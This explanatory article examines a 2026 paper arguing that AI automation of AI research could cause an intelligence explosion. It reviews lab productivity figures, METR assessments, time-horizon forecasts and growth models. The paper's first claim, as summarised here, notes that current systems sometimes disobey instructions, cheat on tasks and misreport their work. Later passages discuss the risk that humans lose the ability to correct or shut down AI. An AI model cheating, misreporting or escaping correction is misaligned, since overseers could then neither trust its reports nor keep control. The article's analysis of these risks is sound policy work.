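# The September 2026 Call by Hinton, Bengio and AI Lab Researchers for State Oversight of Automated AI Research

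## The paper and the idea of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems, compressing years of progress at today's pace into months or less. Scientists have discussed the idea since at least the 1960s. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems are taking over AI research and development (R&D) quickly enough that an intelligence explosion could follow, and that governments should monitor the process, find ways to steer it and prepare for its effects.

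The paper appeared on 28 September 2026 and has 22 authors. The lead author is Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI governance think tank. The others include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, along with economists, a philosopher and several researchers from the companies that build the most capable AI. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy (CASP), at the University of Cambridge, hosts the text. About eight pages cover the evidence, the possible effects and the policy options, and supplementary notes contain the calculations.

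GovAI posted a one-page summary the same day, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which is blunter than the paper. Chan and colleagues write that policymakers "should consider" limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period. In the summary, GovAI calls this a "speed limit on capabilities growth". GovAI also writes of "superintelligent" systems where the paper mostly has "superhuman" ones. An AI system can be superhuman in a single field, such as mathematics, but superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

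### How a frontier model is made

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings. During training, the network makes guesses about huge amounts of text and other data, and an automated procedure adjusts the settings to reduce its errors. The lab's staff create everything around the model: the training code, data sets, tests, and software that spreads the work over thousands of chips.

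Work on a new model starts with ideas for improving that procedure, such as a better way to filter data or a change to the network's design. Researchers test each idea on small models, because a full-size trial would cost too much, and estimate from the results whether the gain will hold at larger scale. The ideas that pass go into one large training run, which can take three months or more. In further rounds of training, the model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. The lab then tests the model for ability and dangerous behaviour and releases it, often after its own staff have used it for some time. All of this uses the lab's compute, the computing power available for training, testing and running AI models.

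AI systems now take part in nearly every step of AI research, but to varying degrees. They mostly work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps with tools such as code and the web. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The company's researchers increased their use of agents for every kind of research activity between January and August 2026. In January they used agents mostly to write code, and their use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs grew a great deal afterwards. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents produced. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

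The division of labour at Anthropic is similar. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its model Claude can find its own way to solve a loosely described engineering problem, and can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours it traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting, which would normally take two to three days. Claude is much weaker at choosing which problems deserve attention. Anthropic sees that gap in judgement as the difference between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor.

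AI research automation is a shift in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, while people supervise less and less.

### Two terms that are easy to confuse

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic reserves the term for the extreme case, a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and adds that "we are not there yet". The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term much more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He includes every stage from humans doing almost all the work to humans doing none, as well as loops whose gains soon stop. The broader sense fits the September paper better, because the mechanism the paper describes starts while people still do some of the work.

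An intelligence explosion is one possible result of such a loop. Chan and colleagues define it by speed alone, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A lab could therefore have recursive self-improvement for a long time without an explosion.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, multiplies three yearly trends: better hardware (about 1.5 times), more spending on hardware (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). Together they give a roughly tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. This growth is already exponential and has been fairly steady. The glossary of *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes an intelligence explosion as AI building ever better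 AI, with exponential growth as the result. The September paper uses the term for a break with the "rapid but largely steady progress" of recent years, so exponential growth at the present rate would not qualify. Its authors admit that they have no precise test for when an explosion has begun.

The definition also does not require growth towards infinity, the mathematical "singularity" that gives some writing on the subject its mystical tone. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects that to happen.

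### Good's argument, and what has changed since

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

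Quotations often stop there and omit Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. The excerpt from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Bookmate includes the condition. Good was nonetheless enthusiastic about building such a machine. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* quotes him as writing that human survival depends on building one early, and that one would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, a prediction that proved wrong.

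The forecast failed, but the argument does not depend on the date. Its weakness is that, as Ord notes, Good took for granted that the step repeats, with the first machine building a second and the second building a third. In the passage, Good does not explain why each step should be as easy as the last, how long a step takes or what resources it uses. If each improvement were twice as hard to find as the one before, machines could keep designing better machines, but progress would still slow down.

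Later writers often turned the idea into a story about one machine rewriting itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes machines becoming smart enough "to make themselves smarter". The computer scientist Toby Walsh used the same picture in order to criticise it. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) supposes a machine that can redesign itself and whose intelligence then grows exponentially. Good wrote about machines designing other machines, which is closer to what Chan and colleagues have in mind.

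In Chan and colleagues' version, the loop runs through a lab's research process. Many copies of an AI system propose ideas, write code, run experiments and help train the next model. The lab then uses that model for the same tasks, and the cycle repeats. No system needs to understand or edit its own settings. A system that is good at AI research and little else could drive the process, so it does not require a machine that surpasses everyone at everything. This version of the argument is also easier to check, because a research process has a staff, a budget, a stock of chips and a schedule. One can examine how much of the work AI does, how long each round takes and where it gets stuck. Chan and colleagues replace Good's "unquestionably" with "could", and they discuss four kinds of friction that might hold the process back.

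### Three feedback loops

Software is only one of the things that AI could improve. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. AI can write better software, which they define to include training methods, data and everything else apart from the chips. It can also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. They attach numbers to each loop but stress that the numbers are very rough.

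| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at frontier labs | Training a new model: about three months | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Research at chip companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Refitting factories and producing new chips: many months | 65% | About a millionfold |
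| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories, including physical labour | Building new factories: years | 80% | About a hundred thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

The percentages are conditional on AI having already automated the work in question, and they exclude human obstacles such as regulation or war. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect the loops to start in the order shown in the table and to add to one another. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% with software and chip design running together, and at about 90% with all three.

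Chan and colleagues rely mainly on the first loop. They are concerned with a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms and methods alone drive progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. They focus on this because AI systems are improving quickly at this kind of work, and because a lab can use a better system in its research almost as soon as the system is trained, whereas new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Training still takes months, which they count among the frictions.

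So the paper's case rests on the software loop, the fastest of the loops but also the one that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill thought least likely to accelerate by itself. Davidson co-wrote both works. If the software loop turned out to be too weak, an intelligence explosion could still come through chips. It would be slower and involve more companies and countries, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so governments would have more time and more places to intervene.

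### The argument, claim by claim

Chan and colleagues do not number their claims, but their argument breaks into eight.

1. AI systems already do a large part of AI research, and their share is rising fast. The paper asserts this outright, from the labs' own figures and from standard tests. Its authors grant that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and that good test scores do not always make real work faster.

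2. AI systems will do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. The abstract has them "on track" for this. A more exact forecast, that they will handle research projects of several months by mid-2028, comes from extending recent trends, and the authors call such extrapolations tentative.

3. Full automation would give a single lab the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. This number is the effective research workforce: how many such researchers the lab's AI systems could match in output. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems do.

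4. That workforce would improve AI faster than improvements become harder to find. The test is the returns to research effort, written *r*: how many times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it doubles once. Above 1, progress speeds up. The paper cites central estimates above 1, but its authors say that these rest on limited data and simplified models.

5. Nothing else stops the loop. The candidates are shortages of compute, shortages of data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. Here the authors are least sure. They call the evidence on compute mixed and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect, and on slow processes they say they have no direct evidence at all.

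6. A software intelligence explosion is therefore possible. Chan and colleagues describe a "coherent pathway" that fits the existing evidence, and attach no probability to it. In their view the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold but are probably getting close.

7. An explosion would bring the benefits of AI forward and make three dangers worse. New capabilities could arrive faster than society can adapt. People could lose control, in the sense that they could no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. And a state, company or branch of government could escape the checks that others place on it. The authors call all these effects uncertain: AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before the rest, and experiments and supply chains would still take time.

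8. Governments should prepare in advance, because an explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking. Chan and colleagues state the need firmly. They offer the particular measures, such as reporting rules, auditors inside the labs and ways to slow or pause automated research, mostly as options to consider.

The word "explosion" is justified only if claims 4 and 5 are both true. If either is false, the first three can still be true, but the outcome would look more like a scenario Anthropic describes, in which people still choose the direction of research and each of them gets far more done. The policy advice depends less on these two claims. Much of the data that could settle them exists only inside the labs, so doubt about them is a reason to make the labs report that data, but a much weaker reason to give a government the power to halt their research.

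## How much AI research is already done by AI

The paper's first claim is that AI systems already do a large part of AI research. This claim depends mostly on figures Anthropic and OpenAI have published on code, tasks, spending and agent hours. These figures all rose steeply in 2026, but they measure different things, and some have little to do with research.

### Anthropic's share of code

Chan and colleagues start with code. Claude wrote over 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its working software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. This share counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a little low for the working software alone, because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder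 includes files that other software generated.

The figure is fairly reliable as a count of lines, but it is a poor guide to how much research AI does, because AI also changes how much code people produce. Suppose a researcher who writes 100 lines a day starts asking an AI system for another 400 lines of minor tools and charts. AI's share of the code is now 80%, but the researcher's own work is unchanged. Some of this happens in practice. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that 27% of Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. A discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, includes a guess that engineers with 90% AI-written code might be less than twice as productive, because so much of the extra code has little value.

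The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

### Where the 26% comes from

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a more direct measure: the share of the company's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. It is the source of the paper's second figure. Chan and colleagues give this share as 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), puts the starting figure at below 1% in February and describes the method.

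Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It grouped them into 542 types at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out the tasks and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned automation levels using a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration to AL4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person only supervises, and AL5, where no person takes part. The 26% corresponds to AL4. None of the work reached AL5, and over 90% was at collaboration or above.

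A measure with a threshold can jump even when the underlying change is gradual. A task on which Claude needs one correction from an engineer doesn't count toward the 26%, but it counts in full once the engineer only has to watch. The rise from 1% to 26% therefore reflects how often people still have to step in. It doesn't mean that AI's contribution grew 26-fold, because AI was already doing a good deal of collaborative work that the threshold excluded.

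The other weak point is the rater, since Claude gathered the evidence on its own involvement and another Claude graded it. A model might overrate AI's part because the written records show an agent's work in full but little of a researcher's thinking. It might also underrate AI's part. Without a comparison against human raters, readers cannot judge the size of the error.

### OpenAI's and Google's figures

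For OpenAI and Google, the paper relies on general statements the companies made to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for its first Frontier Risk Report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to non-public information about how the companies use them. OpenAI said that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and that agents help train, evaluate and secure future models. Google said that its staff use AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". Neither company gave a percentage. Anthropic's figure is the only percentage behind the abstract's claim that AI writes "most of the code" inside AI companies.

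OpenAI published its own figures in September. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour; before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. That had reached $2,400 by OpenAI's next report, in November, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the top of the range at $23,000. These figures measure the amount of AI used, not the research it produced. An hour of agent time may be worth far more or far less than an hour of a researcher's time, and the figures would rise even if the agents wasted most of their time.

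In the September report, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Chan and colleagues make a stronger claim in the GovAI summary, writing that OpenAI's systems are "routinely completing" R&D tasks that would take staff days. OpenAI's data from the first half of 2026 do not support "routinely", at least for unassisted work. A researcher had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

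The November report has the most useful figures because they measure whether the work succeeds. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models efficiently for users.

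That spread doesn't fit neatly with the idea that AI masters programming first and research later, because serving code is programming and agents failed at three quarters of it. Chan and colleagues mention a similar weakness in GPT-6, which fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

### Can AI choose what to try next?

One of the paper's more direct examples of research skill is an experiment Anthropic ran in April 2026, in which a team of Claude agents worked on the safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and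 about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Problems with an automatic score are close to ideal for AI agents, because they can try something, check the result and try again thousands of times. Anthropic regularly tests how fast its models can make a small training program run. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Most decisions about the direction of research have no automatic score.

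Chan and colleagues also write that AI systems can "in some situations" predict better than people which next steps are worth taking. In a test by Anthropic, Claude's success depended on how good the researcher's choice had been. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had chosen badly and gone off on a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had done better. The best model won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

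The improvement over five months is good evidence that this kind of judgement is getting better, though it provides no evidence that Claude chooses better than the researchers it works with.

The paper's last example is an automated pipeline that produced ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues note that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

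### How far outsiders can check

AI companies benefit when their AI looks productive. They may also have reasons to withhold figures, since a detailed account of what agents do well could help competitors. METR's work is the main outside check and gives some idea of how large the errors can be.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based this mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because its models had already reached the top of most older tests. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. The weak evidence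 in this case supported a reassuring conclusion, so companies that assess their own models do not always exaggerate what the models can do.

Staff estimates can also be too high. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. One source of error is that people measure speed instead of value. METR (2026) explains in its own survey that people with a fast AI assistant take on extra tasks that suit the assistant and were not worth doing before. They finish these tasks quickly, so their measured speed rises more than the value of their output.

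Controlled trials would avoid this problem, but they have become hard to run. In an early-2025 trial with software developers, METR (2026) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A later trial found some signs of a speed-up, but METR considers them very weak evidence because lower pay had changed who took part and nobody could reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The early result is also out of date for today's tools. METR thinks developers in early 2026 were probably gaining more from AI than a year before.

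The closest outside look came in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let METR interview staff and study about 11 weeks of internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. In the opening of their Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) write that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly, leaving out the limit to well-specified tasks. (The reporter is Kelvin Chan, not the paper's lead author.) They add that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

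The doubling is better evidence than any count of code because it concerns the pace of results, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite unsure how to put it together. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already passed the early warning threshold for automated R&D.

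People disagree about how much a gain in staff productivity speeds up the whole company. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this. If "productivity" means how fast staff get through their work, Anthropic's estimate implies they would need to work about 40 times faster, while Redwood estimates that about 5 times faster would be enough. METR later found a doubling, which fits Redwood's estimate more easily than Anthropic's, even if it applies only to well-specified tasks.

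### Time horizons

The labs' figures cover months. For a trend over years, Chan and colleagues use METR's time horizons, which measure AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, and the model may be much faster.

METR measures how long people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering. It then runs a model on all of them and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which it reaches 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads an 80% horizon off the same curve, and that this is always much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon only about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 80% horizon is the more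 relevant figure for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

AI models can complete increasingly long tasks, measured by how long the tasks take people. Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. For Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, at the upper end of what its tasks could measure. The January 2026 version of the test has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, so it can barely distinguish a model that can do two days of work from one that can do a week's. In November, METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

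### From hours to months by mid-2028

The paper's mid-2028 forecast for projects of several months extends this trend. According to Chan and colleagues, time horizons doubled about every 7 months until 2024 and have doubled about every 3 months since. If a horizon starts at *H* hours and doubles every *d* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours after *t* months.

If the 12 hours of Opus 4.6 doubled every 3 months, they would double 9.3 times in the 28 months from February 2026 to June 2028, reaching about 7,700 hours. That is nearly four years of full-time work, far more than the "several months" in the paper. A three-month project takes about 500 hours, which AI would reach in mid-2027 on the same trend.

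The paper's forecast would therefore still hold if the trend were slower, with a doubling time of up to about 5 months. Estimates of the doubling time differ. Anthropic gives about 4 months, and a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives about 3.5. Epoch AI found a speed-up of only 40% in METR's data from October 2024, which would shorten a 7-month doubling time to about 5 months. Growth in its own index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, sped up by 90% in the same year.

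The forecast's starting point is the bigger problem. The best models of early 2026 could complete METR tasks involving 12 hours of work about half the time. In October 2026, agents working unaided succeeded at slightly under half of the real research tasks at OpenAI that take two to four hours. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but OpenAI's is much closer to what the forecast is about. The table shows, for each starting point, how long a task AI could complete half the time in June 2028. It uses 3 hours in October 2026 as a rough stand-in for OpenAI's result and assumes a 40-hour working week.

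| Doubling time | From 12 hours in February 2026 (METR's tasks) | From 3 hours in October 2026 (OpenAI's research tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Nearly 4 years | About 8 weeks |
| 3.5 months | About 18 months | About 4 weeks |
| 4 months | About 9 months | About 2.5 weeks |
| 7 months | About 5 weeks | About 3 days |

With the lower starting point, only the fastest trend approaches project lengths of several months by mid-2028. Requiring a higher success rate has a similar effect. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon, it reaches 500 hours in spring 2028 with a doubling time of 3 months, or in early 2029 with a doubling time of 4 months.

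There are good reasons to expect AI's performance on real work to lag behind its performance on the test. METR chooses tasks with clear criteria for success, so an agent can check its own progress, and *METR Time Horizons* points out that the labs put disproportionate effort into coding. Chan and colleagues themselves cite research in which many AI-written code changes passed a standard test but were not good enough for a project to accept. Such a gap delays the forecast but need not stop the trend. If real tasks are always four times harder than test tasks of the same length, the delay is two doublings, or six months to a little over a year. The forecast fails only if the gap widens as projects get longer, which could happen if long projects depend more on choosing the right question. No test yet has enough month-long tasks to show whether the gap widens.

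### Forecasts of full automation

In the spring of 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the paper's authors, wrote in his newsletter that there was a 60% or greater chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. By this he meant a system powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor without help. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought a small model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two.

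Clark's evidence comes mostly from public tests. On SWE-Bench, where models must fix real software faults, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code, the best score rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in fifteen months. AI did less well on PostTrainBench, where models try to improve smaller models by further training. The best systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by human researchers.

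Clark concludes from this that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering. He is less sure about research, but he argues that the field rarely depends on brilliant ideas. Researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. In his view, an uncreative AI could continue this cycle, though more slowly than one with new ideas. His argument is plausible for the engineering he describes but weaker for deciding which experiments to run with scarce compute, a choice people at OpenAI still make.

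OpenAI's target is earlier than Clark's forecast but more modest. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as a system that works under human supervision. People would still choose the direction and judge the results, so OpenAI could meet its target even if Clark's forecast turned out wrong. A target is not a prediction, but by its own measurements OpenAI met the one it announced in autumn 2025, which was to have the research intern by September 2026.

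## The calculation behind a year of progress in five weeks

The September paper argues that progress would speed up a great deal if AI systems came to do all of a frontier lab's research. That argument depends on how much research labour the lab would have and how quickly that labour would improve the AI systems that supply it. The supplementary notes cover both. The workforce estimate comes from a single division. The five-week figure comes from a growth model that doesn't use the workforce estimate, so an error in one doesn't affect the other.

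### Millions of researchers from one lab's chips

The effective research workforce is the number of tokens a lab can generate in a day, divided by the number equivalent to one researcher's day of work. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, about three quarters of a word. Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day and a researcher's day of work at 500,000 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a factor of ten either way, so their range is 2 million to 200 million, though in the main text they claim only "at least millions". Press accounts that give 2 to 20 million leave out the part of the range above the central estimate.

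The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), which starts with OpenAI's chips. OpenAI then had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, for running models. This share, 44% of its total, could perform about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day in practice. The rest was used for training and experiments. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips running models could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI compared this with actual use. About 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for outside software that calls the models, come to 20 trillion tokens. The paper's 10 trillion is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, especially as OpenAI's spending on compute had been doubling every year.

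The number of tokens in a researcher-day is much less certain. Chan and colleagues take it from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. That is how much the models wrote in the time allowed, which may be far from what they would need to write to match an expert's day of work. Epoch AI made two other estimates. One uses the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words a minute, which gives 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The other uses GPT-5's output on software tasks that take a person an hour. It used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on these tasks, which gives 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

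The most important assumption is that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems, which cannot yet do the whole job at any price. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who both later joined the September paper, considered a much worse case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In that case, the first systems to match human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, and ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people.

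The table keeps OpenAI's capacity at 10 trillion tokens a day and changes only the tokens per researcher-day.

| Tokens per researcher-day | Basis | Effective research workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Low end of the paper's range | 200 million |
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 42 million |
| 500,000 | Models on RE-Bench | 20 million |
| 800,000 to 8 million | GPT-5 on software tasks | 1.3 to 12.5 million |
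| 5 million | High end of the paper's range | 2 million |
| 500 million | RE-Bench figure, with experts' work costing 1,000 times more | 20,000 |

The last row is not far above the thousands of researchers that frontier labs employ now, but the gap might soon widen. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware. At those rates, the workforce would grow a hundredfold in eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

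The estimate also assumes that every token goes to research. OpenAI mostly uses this capacity to serve customers, and a lab that used nine tenths of it for customers would have 2 million AI researchers instead of 20 million. The claim of "millions" can therefore hold despite errors in most of the inputs, though not a thousandfold error in the running cost.

### Why the threshold is at 1

A huge workforce would give research a one-time speedup. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on *r*, the number of software doublings that each doubling of total research effort brings.

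Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model. A lab has a fixed stock of chips and one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. The software keeps improving, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. Eth and Davidson call this a "fizzle".

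If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case they get harder more slowly than the workforce grows. Progress stays at a constant pace when each doubling needs exactly twice as much work as the one before, which is where *r* equals 1. In the fizzle *r* is about 0.63, and in the accelerating case it is about 1.7.

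In symbols, let *C* be the total research effort so far and *A* the level of the software, both set to 1 at the start. Then

*A* = *C*^*r*

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort added each year is proportional to *A*, because software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour. If that yearly effort is *kA*, the growth rate of the software is

*g* = *r* × *k* × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

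When *r* is above 1, the exponent is positive, so growth speeds up as the software improves. At exactly 1, the exponent is zero and growth is steady. Below 1, it is negative and growth slows.

The same equation gives the time an acceleration takes. It implies that 1/*g* falls by the same amount, (*r* − 1)/*r*, every year. For growth to become ten times faster, 1/*g* has to lose nine tenths of its starting value. If the starting growth rate is *g*₀, this takes

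0.9*r* / ((*r* − 1) × *g*₀) years.

### From *r* to five weeks

Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months, which makes *g*₀ about 1.85 a year. The table applies the formula to three values of *r* within the range the paper cites.

| *r* | Time until growth is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.9 years | 1,000,000-fold |
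| 1.5 | 1.5 years | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.0 year | 130-fold |

The right-hand column matters because the formula assumes that *r* is constant, but *r* must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes room for between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements in efficiency after full automation. With an *r* of 1.2, growth becomes ten times faster only after a millionfold improvement, or six tenfold improvements, so software could reach its limits at that point. With an *r* of 1.9, there would still be plenty of room for improvement.

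Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general model, common in the economics of innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the amount of research labour at a given moment. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their *r* is λ/β, and the simpler formula above is the case where λ is 1. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages over three subfields of AI research, so *r* is about 1.39.

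With *E* proportional to *A*, the growth rate rises as *A*^0.39. Each doubling of the software makes growth 1.31 times faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times faster after 8.5 doublings, which the paper rounds up to 9. The first takes 4.5 months, and all nine take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At ten times today's pace, 52 weeks of progress take about five. The calculation uses central estimates throughout, although 董静 presents the five weeks as an extreme case in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (2026). It leaves out possible shortages of compute and data, and the 17 months begin only when AI does all the research. The year of progress here means software progress. According to Google DeepMind's figures, better algorithms account for a little under half of the present growth in effective compute, and more and better chips account for the rest.

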